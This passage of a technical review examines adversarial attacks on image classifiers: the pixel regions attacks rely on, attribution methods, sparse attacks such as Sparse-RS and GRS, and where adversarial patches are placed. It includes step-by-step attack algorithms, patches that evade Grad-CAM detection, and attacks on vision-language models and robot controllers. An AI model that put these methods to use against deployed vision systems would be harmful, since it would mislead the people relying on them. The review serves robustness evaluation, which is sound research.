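Wang and colleagues ran targeted attacks on three networks and four datasets. In a portrait, the ℓ∞ attack changed all parts of the image about equally, but the savings came mostly from the face. The regions an ℓ∞ attack changes are therefore a poor guide to the regions it needs. For ℓ2 attacks, the regions with the largest changes usually also had the largest savings.

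They then compared the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, using an overlap score from 0 to 1. The maps of savings overlapped by 0.68 to 0.76 on average, and the maps of where the changes were largest by 0.47 to 0.67. This is modest evidence that the same regions matter under both norms, because two unrelated maps with values spread evenly from 0 to 1 would score about 0.5, and each average covers only ten images.

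For some squares in the maps, giving the attacker control of the square as well led the attack to find a larger perturbation. Extra control can't increase the size of the smallest perturbation that works, so the attacks must sometimes have missed it.

Wang and colleagues also split finished ℓ2 perturbations into components. Here they defined v(S) as the target logit minus the correct logit when only part S of the perturbation is applied. They merged neighbouring pixel blocks into a component when the blocks' joint effect differed enough from the sum of their separate effects. The components often cut across recognisable objects, and one covered a neck, some hair and several areas with no obvious meaning.

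| Share of components | Ordinary training | Training on adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly on the object, not the background | 56–69% | 79–90% |
| Mainly lowering the correct logit | 32–63% | 48–83% |

The shares on the object are high partly because Wang and colleagues had cropped each image to the object. But both shares rose with adversarial training in every comparison. Attacks on robust models seem to work more by damaging evidence the model already uses, so attributions may be a better guide to vulnerability for these models than for ordinary ones.

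### Do attacks guided by explanations work better?

A fair test would compare attacks confined to the regions that an explanation ranks highest with attacks confined to random regions of the same size, using the same budget, but few experiments do this.

In *Visually Imperceptible Adversarial Patch Attacks on Digital Images*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2020) used Grad-CAM to find what they call the contributing feature region, then changed only the pixels inside it. Before the attack, they checked that classifiers relied on this region. On CIFAR-10, blacking out everything else lowered accuracy by at most 3%, while blacking out the region lowered it by at least 60%.

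| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Success rate | Values changed, out of 3,072 | Size of change (ℓ2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing feature region | 99.89% | 2,333 | 0.40 |
| Carlini and Wagner, whole image | 97.44% | 3,072 | 0.49 |
| Projected gradient descent, whole image | 93.18% | 3,060 | 2.85 |

These results are weak evidence about location, because the region holds 76% of the image. By Godfrey and colleagues' rule, an attack on a random region of that size would need only about 15% more ℓ2 budget than one with full control. Also, the confined attack's higher success must come from a better optimiser or different settings, since full control is never a disadvantage in itself. Qian and colleagues modified the loss and fixed a constant that Carlini and Wagner's attack normally tunes for each image. On ImageNet, the confined attack again succeeded slightly more often than Carlini and Wagner's,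 but its perturbations were larger (1.33 against 1.13).

*DDSA* (2026) compares attacks on the pixels that an explanation method ranks highest with attacks on random pixels. On CIFAR-10, projected gradient descent still succeeded more than 98% of the time when it could change only the top-ranked 40% of pixels. At every region size tested, changing the top-ranked pixels raised the classifier's loss more than changing random ones did. But a higher loss doesn't always mean more misclassified images, and when the success rate is already this high, changing random pixels might work almost as well.

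*Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* tests attacks on models that read images and write text, comparing high-attention, random and low-attention regions. Attacks on high-attention regions consistently worked best, while attacks on the other two worked about equally well. In that experiment, the attention map helped find the best regions to attack but not rank the rest.

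*CAMERAS* (2021), which introduces a method for making sharper saliency maps, argues against separating the two kinds of region. An adversary looks for the smallest changes with the largest effect, and a saliency map is meant to show the most influential pixels, so perturbations should be a natural test of the map. In the paper's own example, confining projected gradient descent to the map's important regions made the attack harder to see without making it less effective. The argument is sound for maps of sensitivity, but it doesn't apply to an attribution such as feature 1's, which is large because of the effect of removing the feature.

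Shirian and Vadaei still have the best-controlled result on location, having compared their map with shuffled and reversed copies. Their map uses plain gradients.

### Using attacks to define importance

Hsieh and colleagues avoid choosing a filler by using an attack to measure which features are relevant. For a set S, they find the smallest perturbation to the features in S that changes the prediction. If S is a good set of relevant features, this perturbation should be small, and changing the prediction through the features outside S should take a large one. In the two-feature example, changing the prediction takes a perturbation of 0.12 to feature 2 or 0.55 to feature 1, so feature 2 is more relevant. To score a ranking of features, they repeat the measurement for the top feature, the top two and so on.

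They estimate these sizes with projected gradient descent, which can overstate them because the attack may miss a smaller perturbation. *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (2022) uses verified bounds instead.

*What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAMS, a method that looks for the smallest visible area that keeps the model's output close to the original when a mixture of blurred and distorted copies of the image replaces everything else. SEAMS can leave out a pixel with a steep gradient, because the rest of the image may contain the same information. Different architectures often needed different areas, even when those areas preserved the output equally well.

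The visible area resembles an AXp but doesn't guarantee the prediction, because SEAMS tests only its own replacements for the hidden pixels. An adversary who controls those pixels can choose replacements that are far more likely to change the prediction.

### The dispute over Shapley values

SHAP, probably the most widely used attribution tool, estimates Shapley values with v(S) defined as the classifier's average output when the features in S keep their values and the others vary. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, argue that this definition can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. One of their examples is a model with two features, each 0 or 1:

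- if x₁ = 1, the output is 1, whatever x₂ is,
- if x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the output is 1.5, and
- if x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0, the output is −0.5.

At the input (1, 1), the output is 1. An adversary can change this output if and only if they control feature 1. In logic-based explanation, {1} is both the only contrastive explanation (CXp) and the only abductive explanation (AXp).

The Shapley values suggest the opposite. When all four inputs are equally likely, the average output is 0.75. Fixing feature 1 at 1 raises the average to 1, and fixing feature 2 at 1 raises it to 1.25. With both fixed at 1, the output is 1.

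| | Change when fixed first | Change when fixed second | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 | 1 − 1.25 = −0.25 | 0 |
| Feature 2 | 1.25 − 0.75 = 0.5 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0.25 |

Feature 1 scores zero because its two effects cancel out. Létoffé and colleagues also construct continuous models with this problem, so the problem doesn't depend on sudden jumps in the output.

Their remedy keeps the Shapley formula but changes v, setting v(S) to 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction and to 0 otherwise. In the example, v is 1 for any set that includes feature 1, so feature 1 scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0. In general, a feature's corrected score is zero exactly when it belongs to no AXp.

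SHAP correctly measures how knowing that x₂ = 1 changes the average output, which rises from 0.75 to 1.25, but this isn't what an adversary or a defender needs to know. The dispute is therefore about the choice of v, not Shapley's averaging. The objection doesn't apply to the savings that Wang and colleagues computed, because their v already measures the effort an attack requires.

The corrected scores are hard to compute for large models. The tool nuSHAP estimates them from a sample of inputs, and counts a set of features as a guarantee if no sampled input contradicts it. Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's top five features with SHAP's on eleven datasets, using a scale where 1 means identical rankings. The average agreement ranged from 0 for handwritten digits to 0.84 for iris flowers. They conclude that the two rankings are essentially uncorrelated, but that is too strong for the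 iris data.

The disagreement on digits doesn't show that nuSHAP is right, either. With 784 pixels, few sampled images will match the original on even a small set of pixels, so many sets may appear to guarantee the classifier's output when they don't. Nobody in that experiment attacked the features that either tool ranked highest, which would directly test whether those features matter to an adversary.

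### Maps that mislead

An adversary can sometimes change the prediction and control the explanation at once. *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (2018) optimised a patch to cause a chosen misclassification while staying out of the Grad-CAM map. An ordinary patch succeeded 94.3% of the time and accounted for 37.9% of the map's energy. The hidden patch succeeded 94.7% of the time and accounted for 3.2%, although the network had been trained further to improve its Grad-CAM maps. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018) describes an attack that spreads its changes over the image and keeps the map close to the original. Both this attack and projected gradient descent succeeded every time, but this attack changed the Grad-CAM map only about a third as much.

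*SentiNet* (2018), which detects patches using Grad-CAM, provides evidence that the regions do overlap. Shrinking a patch's trace in the Grad-CAM map weakened the attack, and patches both fooled the classifier and escaped detection only about 10% of the time. This may be because SentiNet is designed for patches that work on many images, which are harder to hide than patches made for a single image.

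An adversary may also want to change only the explanation. *eXIAA* (2025) does this by copying the pixels with the highest attributions from one image into another.

A dishonest developer can also exploit the way a method fills in absent features. Suppose two features are always equal in real data, and one classifier uses only the first while another uses only the second. The classifiers agree on every realistic input, but their attributions can differ greatly with baseline or marginal filling. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* links this gap to known attacks on SHAP and on LIME, a similar tool. In the paper's synthetic test, conditional filling made the attributions nearly the same. This is a drawback for judging vulnerability, because an adversary who controls only the first feature can fool only the first classifier, and conditional filling hides that difference.

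A good attribution map can change after a small perturbation. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robustness* that common tests of attribution methods don't account for changes in the model's output, and so count weaknesses in the network as faults of the method. In the two-feature example, lowering feature 1 from 0.9 to 0.4 takes it out of saturation and raises its slope from 0 to 4. A gradient map should change then, because feature 1 has become much easier to attack.

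## How do attacks find the few pixels worth changing?

A sparse attack has to find k features that change the prediction when modified, whereas gradient scores and attributions only rank features. Most research on sparse attacks concerns images and limits the number of changed pixels.

### Choosing pixels and colours together

The adversary must choose which pixels to change and a new colour for each one. It must make these choices together, because a pixel that has no effect in one colour may change the classification in another, and its best colour can depend on which other pixels have changed.

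Some attacks look for the smallest number of changes that works:

minimise ‖δ‖₀ so that κ(x + δ) ≠ c and every feature of x + δ stays between 0 and 1

Other attacks fix the number of pixels, k, and try to push the margin below zero. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) note in *σ-zero* that finding the true minimum is NP-hard. Even if each colour value can only be 0 or 1, there are about 10⁶⁰ ways to choose 20 pixels and their colours in a 32 × 32 pixel image.

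Gradient steps work poorly under a limit on the number of pixels changed. The ℓ0 norm counts a change of 0.001 the same as a change of 1, so it has no useful gradient. The midpoint of two attacks that each change 20 pixels may also change 40, which breaks a 20-pixel limit. An attack that takes an ordinary gradient step must therefore discard most of it to stay within the limit. Croce and colleagues tested such an attack on a VGG network for ImageNet with a limit of 50 pixels. The robust error was 87.0%, compared with 98.2% for a random search that used no gradients.

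### From one pixel to sparse projected gradient descent

*SegPAR* (Song, Go and colleagues, 2026) reports that the one-pixel attack, published in 2019, used differential evolution. This method starts with a population of candidates, here pixel positions and colours, combines them to make new ones and keeps those that work better. The search needs the classifier's scores but not its gradients.

SparseFool, also from 2019, approximates the decision boundary as flat and uses the ℓ1 norm to favor changing few pixels, as Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*. It doesn't cap the number of pixels it changes, and its success rate drops sharply when a test imposes a cap.

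Sparse-RS, the random search that Croce and colleagues introduced in 2020, starts with k random pixels and sets each of their colour values to 0 or 1 at random. At each step it swaps some of these pixels for others, gives the new ones random extreme colours and runs the classifier. In an untargeted attack, it keeps the swap only if the loss, usually the margin, falls. It swaps fewer pixels at a time as the search goes on. Unlike the saliency map attack (JSMA), it can drop a pixel it chose earlier. With 150 pixels, it fooled VGG on every image tested, with a mean of 171 queries and a median of 25.

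σ-zero (2024) makes the number of changes differentiable by replacing it with the sum of

δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + 0.001)

over all features. A change of 0.01 then counts as 0.09, a change of 0.1 as 0.91 and a change of 1 as almost 1. On its own, this sum leads the attack to change every feature slightly. After each step, σ-zero therefore cancels any change below a threshold, which it raises when the image already fools the classifier and lowers when it doesn't. On an ordinary ResNet-18 for ImageNet, the median attack changed only five colour values.

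*Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) introduced sparse projected gradient descent, which multiplies a colour change for every pixel by a control mask and optimises both. Each pixel has a continuous score, and the mask selects the k pixels with the highest scores. The attack follows the gradient to update the scores and the colour changes. Small changes in the scores often leave the mask the same, so the attack draws new random scores if the mask hasn't changed for three steps in a row.

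Zhong and Liu use two versions of this attack. One updates the colours of only the k chosen pixels, which refines the current set. The other updates the colours of all pixels, so a pixel that enters the mask later may already have a useful colour.

### Why evaluations combine several attacks

None of these attacks is reliably the strongest. Zhong and Liu tested them on CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist different kinds of attack, allowing each attack to change at most 20 pixels. The table gives robust accuracy, the share of all images the classifier still gets right under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

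| Attacks the network was trained against | Sparse-RS | Sparse PGD, chosen pixels | Sparse PGD, all pixels | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 6.1% | 9.0% | 15.6% | 5.3% |
| ℓ2 | 10.5% | 6.3% | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| ℓ1 | 25.0% | 17.9% | 18.8% | 16.9% |
| Sparse | 36.2% | 75.9% | 75.3% | 36.2% |

The last network withstands attacks on at most 36% of images, but testing it with sparse projected gradient descent alone would put the figure at about three quarters. The network had trained on examples from that same attack (sparse adversarial training), so its gradients may be especially misleading.

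Zhong and Liu therefore combined the three in sparse-AutoAttack, an ensemble that has since served as a standard test. It runs each attack for up to 10,000 steps and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. To save time, later attacks run only on images that the earlier ones failed to break.

### Proposing changes and accepting them

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) examines why the ensemble is necessary and whether one attack could replace it. It describes every sparse attack on pixels as a local search with a proposal that generates new pixels and colours and an acceptance rule that determines whether the search moves to them.

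Sparse projected gradient descent uses the gradient to choose each change and accepts every one, even those that make the attack worse, so it fails when the gradient is misleading. Sparse-RS chooses pixels and colours without using the gradient and accepts only changes that improve the attack. This makes it slower than necessary when the gradient could have helped.

The paper uses a simplified image of N = 1,024 pixels, 50 of which are helpful, to show how much the acceptance rule matters. The adversary can change k = 20 pixels and succeeds if at least 10 of them are helpful. The gradient carries no information about which pixels are helpful.

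Suppose first that the search accepts every proposal. The 20 pixels are then no better than a random set at any step, and the chance that at least 10 of them are helpful is at most

C(20, 10) × (50/1024)¹⁰ ≈ 184,756 × 7.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁸

where C(20, 10) is the number of ways to choose 10 pixels from 20. That is at best one success in about 7 × 10⁷ steps.

Now suppose the search swaps one random pixel at a time and keeps a swap only if the margin falls. With j helpful pixels in the set, a swap is an improvement if it removes an unhelpful pixel and adds a helpful one. The probability of this is

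(20 − j)/20 × (50 − j)/1004

The first helpful pixel takes about 20 steps to find, since 50 of the 1,004 pixels outside the set are helpful. The tenth takes about 45, because fewer helpful pixels remain outside the set and some swaps would remove a helpful pixel already in it. Finding all ten takes about 300 steps.

The difference comes entirely from keeping the pixels that help. The calculation assumes that each helpful pixel lowers the margin by the same amount, regardless of which other pixels are changed. Real pixels don't fit this assumption exactly, but in the paper's measurements the effect of a swap was close to the sum of the effects of adding one pixel and removing the other (correlations of 0.95 to 1.00).

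### How wrong can the gradient be about one pixel?

The gradient predicts the effect of a very small change, while a sparse attack may turn a pixel from black to white. The same paper bounds the resulting error. If g is the margin's gradient for one pixel, v the change to that pixel and C the number of colour values, then

|true change in margin − g·v| ≤ λC/2

Here λ limits how fast the pixel's gradient can change as its colour changes. In the proof, the pixel's colour moves in a straight line from its old value to its new one, a total change of v. After a fraction t of this change, the gradient has shifted by at most λt‖v‖, so the prediction's error grows by at most λt‖v‖² per unit of t. Integrating from t = 0 to t = 1 bounds the total error by λ‖v‖²/2, which is at most λC/2 because each of the C colour values changes by at most 1.

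For example, if a colour pixel has λ = 0.2, the error can be as large as 0.3. A predicted fall of 0.5 in the margin guarantees a real fall of at least 0.2, but a predicted fall of 0.2 could really be a rise of 0.1. An attacker can be sure that one such pixel is better than another only if their predicted effects differ by more than 0.6.

Gradients predict the effect of small changes more reliably. If each colour value can move by only 8/255, the predicted effect is about 32 times smaller than for a change across the full range, but the bound on the error is about 1,000 times smaller. A gradient map can therefore be accurate for a faint perturbation but useless for a sparse attack on the same image.

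The bound shows how the gradient can fail, but we can't use it to predict when, because the paper doesn't estimate λ. ReLU networks also have sudden changes of slope, so the smoothness that the bound assumes holds only between those changes.

### What the gradient gets right during a search

The paper instead measures how often the gradient is right. It ran a search on 12 CIFAR-10 networks and 5 ImageNet networks, paused it before step 1,000 and took 64 images per network that the search hadn't yet broken. For each image, it calculated

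- the predicted benefit of adding each unchanged pixel, in the extreme colour that the gradient favours, and
- the predicted cost of removing each changed pixel, meaning restoring its original colour.

It then made each of these changes separately and ran the network to measure the true effect. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and true effects, which is 1 if the two rankings are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

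| Networks | Pixels to add | Pixels to remove |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10, nine robust | 0.11 to 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10, two trained against sparse attacks | −0.24 and −0.17 | −0.15 and −0.14 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | −0.17 | 0.43 |
| ImageNet, four robust | 0.06 to 0.12 | 0.63 to 0.65 |

On the robust ImageNet networks, the gradient barely helps in choosing which pixel to change next, but it helps considerably in finding which changed pixel matters least. The bound doesn't explain this difference, since restoring a pixel can be as large a change as altering it. On the networks trained against sparse attacks, using the gradient for either choice is somewhat worse than choosing at random.

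The sample leaves out images that the search broke quickly, and the gradient may be more reliable on those.

The sign of the gradient also helps choose a colour. A pixel has eight extreme colours, so a random guess picks the best one 12.5% of the time. The gradient's choice was best in 26% to 36% of cases on the nine robust CIFAR-10 networks and in 15% to 23% on ImageNet. On the two networks trained against sparse attacks, it did no better than guessing.

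### An attack built on these measurements

The paper's own attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), uses the gradient for proposals and the true loss for acceptance. It starts with k random pixels in random colours, then repeats these steps:

1. Use the gradient to score every pixel the search could add or remove.
2. Draw some pixels to add, slightly favouring those with a high predicted benefit.
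3. Draw the same number to remove, strongly favouring those with a low predicted cost.
4. Give each new pixel the extreme colour that the gradient's signs favour.
5. Run the network and keep the swap only if the margin falls. Otherwise, avoid proposing these pixels again until a swap succeeds or the search runs short of new ones.

A temperature T controls how strongly the search favours high scores. The probability of drawing a pixel is proportional to exp(z/T), where z is how many standard deviations its score lies above the average. GRS uses T = 4 for additions, so a pixel with z = 2 is 1.6 times as likely to be drawn as an average one. For removals it uses T = 1, which makes such a pixel 7.4 times as likely to be drawn.

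Following the gradient more closely when adding pixels weakened the attack. Robust accuracy on two ImageNet networks was 13.0% and 11.0% when T = 1 was used for additions too, compared with 7.4% and 7.8% at T = 4. A few pixels had such extreme scores that the search kept proposing them instead of other pixels.

### How does it compare with the ensemble?

The main test covers 13 combinations of network and pixel limit on CIFAR-10 and five ImageNet networks with a limit of 50 pixels. GRS was significantly stronger than sparse-AutoAttack in eight of these 18 settings and significantly weaker in one. In the other nine, the difference wasn't statistically significant. The table shows robust accuracy for five of the settings, including the one where GRS was weaker.

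| Network | Best single attack in the ensemble | Whole ensemble | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ∞ attacks (Gowal) | 7.2% | 6.3% | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ2 attacks (Sehwag) | 5.8% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against sparse attacks (sTRADES) | 61.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 3.7% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| ImageNet, robust XCiT | 30.5% | 28.4% | 26.4% |

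GRS also needs less computation. If a backward pass takes as much computation as two forward passes, GRS uses the equivalent of 30,000 forward passes per image, while the ensemble uses up to 70,000.

The acceptance rule made by far the largest difference. When GRS accepted every proposal, robust accuracy rose by 9.1 to 29.2 percentage points in the settings tested. On sTRADES it rose from 58.0% to 87.2%, making the attack weaker than either version of sparse projected gradient descent.

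GRS beat Sparse-RS by 3.4 points on sTRADES, even though the gradient's rankings are reversed there and its choice of colour is no better than chance. An earlier version of GRS became slightly weaker when random proposals replaced its gradient-based ones. The paper doesn't explain the mismatch between the gradient measurements and these results, so the correlations for single changes aren't enough to determine whether gradients help over a long search.

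The same tests put σ-zero at a disadvantage against GRS, because they limit the number of pixels changed, while σ-zero minimises the number of colour values changed. Changing one colour value in each of three pixels counts the same for σ-zero as changing all three in one pixel, but it uses up three times as much of the pixel limit. σ-zero did much worse than GRS in these tests, leaving robust accuracies of 19% to 37% on the nine robust CIFAR-10 networks. In Cinà and colleagues' own tests, which count colour values, σ-zero beat three attacks with fixed limits, including Sparse-RS, in 17 of 18 settings.

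### Can a gradient map show which pixels are vulnerable?

The predicted benefit of adding a pixel is the margin's absolute slope times the pixel's headroom. This direct score did better than SICEM in the two-feature example, but the measurements show that it can still rank single pixels badly.

The highest gradient scores can be the most misleading. On a robust ResNet-18 for ImageNet, adding one of the top 0.1% of pixels (about 50) was predicted to lower the margin by 0.074 on average, but it raised the margin by 0.020. On another robust network, the predicted fall was 0.079, but the margin rose by 0.053. The brightest spots on a gradient map of these networks would therefore be poor places to start a sparse attack. On a robust CIFAR-10 network, the top pixels did lower the margin, but by 0.072 instead of the predicted 0.461.

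These measurements come from images that the search had already partly changed. An attack called GreedyPixel gives some evidence about the original image, because it ranks pixels by their gradients on that image and never revises the order. In the paper's tests, it could change only the top k pixels in that ranking. Robust accuracy on the nine robust CIFAR-10 networks was 48% to 69% under GreedyPixel, compared with 3% to 12% under GRS, so most images had far better sets of pixels than the ones GreedyPixel chose. The comparison doesn't show whether GreedyPixel's sets were better than random ones, and its method of choosing colours may also have made the attack weaker.

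Gradient maps are least reliable for picking out individual pixels that an adversary can change completely. They can still be useful for larger regions or smaller changes, and even a blurred map helped Shirian and Vadaei's attack.

The gradient can be more useful after an attack than before it. On the robust ImageNet networks, it indicated fairly well which of the changed pixels made the attack succeed, so an investigator could use it to choose which to try restoring first.

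### Attacks that change connected regions

Sparse attacks usually scatter their changes across the image, which makes it hard to see which areas are vulnerable. Group-sparse attacks limit the number of pixel groups they change instead of the number of individual pixels. Zhong and Liu's version of sparse projected gradient descent can change a limited number of rows, columns, small squares or other fixed shapes.

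Heshmati and colleagues developed ATOS, which lets the shape of the region emerge from the search. It slides a square window across the image and adds a penalty for each window that contains a change:

1 − exp( −(sum of squared changes in the window) / 2σ² )

As σ shrinks, the penalty approaches 1 for every window that contains a change and stays at 0 for the rest, so the total approaches the number of changed windows.

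Because the windows overlap, changes that are close together touch fewer of them. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the windows are 4 × 4 pixels and move one pixel at a time, so one changed pixel away from the edges touches 16 windows. Sixteen widely separated pixels touch 256 windows, but 16 pixels packed into a 4 × 4 square touch only 49.

ATOS starts with a large σ, which makes the penalty smooth and easy to minimise, then reduces σ in stages. A second, optional penalty limits the largest change to any colour value. The table compares the group version with one that treats each pixel as its own group. Neither version in the table limits the size of the changes.

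| Attack | Pixels changed, single-pixel version | Pixels changed, group version |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 6 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10, least likely class as target | 16 | 52 |
| ImageNet ResNet152, untargeted | 98 | 666 |
| ImageNet ResNet152, least likely class as target | 396 | 1,957 |

Both versions succeeded on every image, but the group version changed 2.5 to 6.8 times as many pixels. This probably overstates how many extra pixels an attack must change to keep its changes together. Once a changed region touches a set of windows, changing more pixels inside the region adds nothing to the penalty, so the attack may change more pixels than it needs to.

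Heshmati and colleagues say that the group version usually changes the fewest pixels of any group attack. In their results, a rival called GSE changed fewer in three of six comparisons, though it didn't always succeed. ATOS did touch the fewest windows in all six. (For one network, the reported numbers of pixels and windows are identical, which is so unlikely that one of them may be a copying error.)

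The regions an attack changes depend on how the network processes an image. One attack made a vision transformer label a chickadee as a vacuum cleaner, and even its scattered changes followed the grid of square patches that the network divides its input into. On ordinary networks, the changed regions only partly overlapped the object.

On two robust networks, the regions were easier to interpret because the changes looked like features of the new class. When the target was "snail", the two networks required visibly different changes to the same photograph. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that attacks on robust models fall mostly on the object, but Heshmati and colleagues give only two photographs as examples.

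ATOS's changes also reportedly overlap more with a gradient-based saliency map than those of an older group attack. This is weak evidence that the changed regions are the ones important to the classifier, because ATOS followed gradients from the same network used to make the map.

### What does a successful attack prove?

A successful sparse attack proves that changing its chosen pixels is enough to fool the classifier, but some of those changes may be unnecessary. Sparse-RS always changes as many pixels as the limit allows, because larger changes tend to succeed sooner, and GRS also keeps exactly k pixels changed throughout.

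Restoring each changed pixel in turn, and leaving it restored if the image still fools the classifier, removes the obvious unnecessary changes. But this tests the remaining pixels with only one set of colours. A smaller set of pixels might work with different colours, and ruling that out takes a verifier like those that find exact minimal sets.

Attacks that look for the smallest set of pixels to change give only an upper limit on its size, and that limit can be far too high. Cinà and colleagues ran eight attacks on the same network and the same handwritten digits. The median number of changed pixels was 463 for SparseFool, 24 for another fast attack and 9 for σ-zero. The best of these attacks before σ-zero changed about 18 pixels in a typical digit, twice as many as σ-zero did, and the true minimum may be lower than σ-zero's result.

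A failed attack does not prove that an image can withstand other attacks. In all 18 main settings, GRS and sparse-AutoAttack each broke at least one image that the other missed.

A successful attack also doesn't show that the adversary needed those particular pixels. In the simplified image with 50 helpful pixels, any 10 of them are enough, so there are about 10 billion smallest sets that work. Finding one of these sets identifies 10 helpful pixels but gives no information about the other 40.

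## Does it matter where a patch or sticker is placed?

Location is easier to study for patch attacks than for sparse attacks, whose pixels are scattered, because a patch's pixels stay together and a tester can try every position. The adversary still has plenty of freedom inside the patch, since a patch of 50 × 50 pixels holds 7,500 colour values while covering only 5% of a 224 × 224 photograph.

Keeping the pixels together also makes the attack practical, because anyone can print a patch and stick it to an object. The patch must then keep working as the camera moves. *AdvScene* (2026), which studies patches in reconstructed real scenes, lists viewpoint, distance, camera pose, apparent size and surroundings as the main things that vary.

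### Training a patch to work anywhere

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, trained a single patch to work on any image, in any position. They looked for the patch p that maximises

E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

Here A rotates and rescales the patch as t specifies, then pastes it into image x at location l. The adversary's target class is ŷ, and E is the average over random images, locations and transformations. Each training step draws new random values for all three and follows the gradient with respect to the patch's pixels. In one test, VGG16 labelled a photograph of a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With a printed patch on the table, it gave the label "toaster" with 99% confidence.

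Optimizing a patch for its average performance over locations can make it less effective at the best ones. Suppose patch A gives the target class a probability of 0.9 at half its positions and 0.001 at the other half, while patch B gives it 0.3 everywhere. The average log-probability is −3.5 for A and −1.2 for B, so B scores higher. But if some other class always has a probability of 0.5 when B is present, B never succeeds, while an adversary who can choose the position succeeds every time with A.

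Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020), in *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, found that patches trained over a wider range of rotation angles worked better on average but had a lower peak success rate.

### Moving a patch and retraining it

Researchers can compare positions either by moving a finished patch, which shows where that patch works, or by optimising a new patch at each position, which shows how vulnerable each position is.

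A patch optimised for one position can fail at another, even where a patch optimised for that second position would work. *TAPDreamer* (2026) attacked FastWAM, a model that controls a robot, so a lower task success rate means a stronger attack. Patches optimised separately at four positions all reduced task success to 0%. When the patch from the upper-left corner was moved to the other three corners, the robot succeeded 93.5% to 95% of the time, about as often as with a random patch.

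*One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) also attacked robot controllers, and moved finished patches without retraining them. For three of the controllers, task success was 35% to 49% when one patch was at its default position, which is tied to an object in the scene. It rose to 75% to 91% when the same patch was elsewhere on the table. Some of this gap may arise because the patch suits its default position.

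### Sweeping a patch across the image

In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025), Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi moved already trained patches across ImageNet photographs two pixels at a time. Their success maps show, for each position, the share of images classified correctly without the patch that the network misclassified with it. The patches came from *ImageNet-Patch* (2022), a public collection of patches trained over random positions, angles and sizes.

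Kimhi and colleagues also tested a way to choose a position without access to the classifier. A separate network estimates which pixels belong to an object, and the patch goes where it covers the most of those pixels. The table gives success rates on ResNet-50.

| Patch | Random position | Position covering most object | Best position for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, 50 × 50 | 39% | 46% | 84% |
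| Plate, 25 × 25 | 19% | 21% | 79% |
| Guitar, 50 × 50 | 32% | 36% | 94% |
| Guitar, 25 × 25 | 19% | 22% | 82% |

The last column shows that many images are vulnerable at some positions but not others. If the figures come from comparable images, the large plate patch works in at least one position on 84% of them, and on those it works at just under half of the positions on average. The corresponding share for the small patches is only about a quarter, so choosing the position matters more for them.

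The guitar patch is more effective than the plate patch at the best position but less effective at random positions. As with patches A and B, which patch is better depends on whether the adversary can choose where to put it.

Placing the patch over the object achieved only about 16% of the possible gain from random to best position for the large plate patch, and 6% for the large guitar patch. Across all the networks and patches in the results table, it improved on random placement by 2 to 7 percentage points, less than the 8-point average given in the paper's text. Most of the best positions were on the object, but many positions on the object had little effect.

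The figures for the best position need some caution because the adversary gets thousands of attempts per image and any wrong class counts as a success. An image near the decision boundary is therefore likely to be misclassified at some position. Even a patch of 10 × 10 pixels, 0.2% of the image, caused an error at some position on about 70% of images. Kimhi and colleagues don't compare this with a plain grey square, which might also cause errors by covering something important. The 110 million runs they report are enough to test every position for only about 11,000 of the 1.5 million combinations of image, patch and size, so the maps can't cover the whole dataset.

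### Optimising position and content together

Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, let the patch move while the attack is still working on its colours. The attack starts with random colours at a random position and repeats these steps:

1. Change the patch's colours by one signed gradient step that raises the loss.
2. Try moving the patch two pixels up, down, left and right, and run the network each time.
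3. Make the move that raises the loss most, or stay put if none does.

The patches were 8 × 8 pixels on 32 × 32 images and were kept out of the central 10 × 10 pixels so that they couldn't simply hide the object. The table gives robust error.

| Images and training | Fixed position near a corner | Random positions | Optimised positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
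| CIFAR-10, with patches at random positions | 51.0% | 60.9% | 63.3% |
| CIFAR-10, with patches at optimised positions | 27.9% | 39.6% | 45.1% |
| Road signs, ordinary | 12.5% | 95.4% | 98.8% |
| Road signs, with patches at random positions | 3.4% | 11.3% | 16.4% |
| Road signs, with patches at optimised positions | 3.3% | 7.4% | 10.6% |

Position makes no difference on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network because the attack works almost everywhere. On the ordinary road-sign network, an attack near the corner adds only about 10 percentage points to the 2.7% error without any attack, while attacks elsewhere cause it to misclassify nearly every image. The attack computed new colours at every position, so this is strong evidence that positions themselves can differ in vulnerability.

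Optimising the position seems to add little over random placement when the random attack gets 33 attempts per image and the best one counts, as in the table. In a shorter test with three attempts, optimising the position raised robust error from 16.8% to 25.7% on the CIFAR-10 network trained with random positions. Some of that gain may come from extra computation, since testing four moves means running the network four more times per step.

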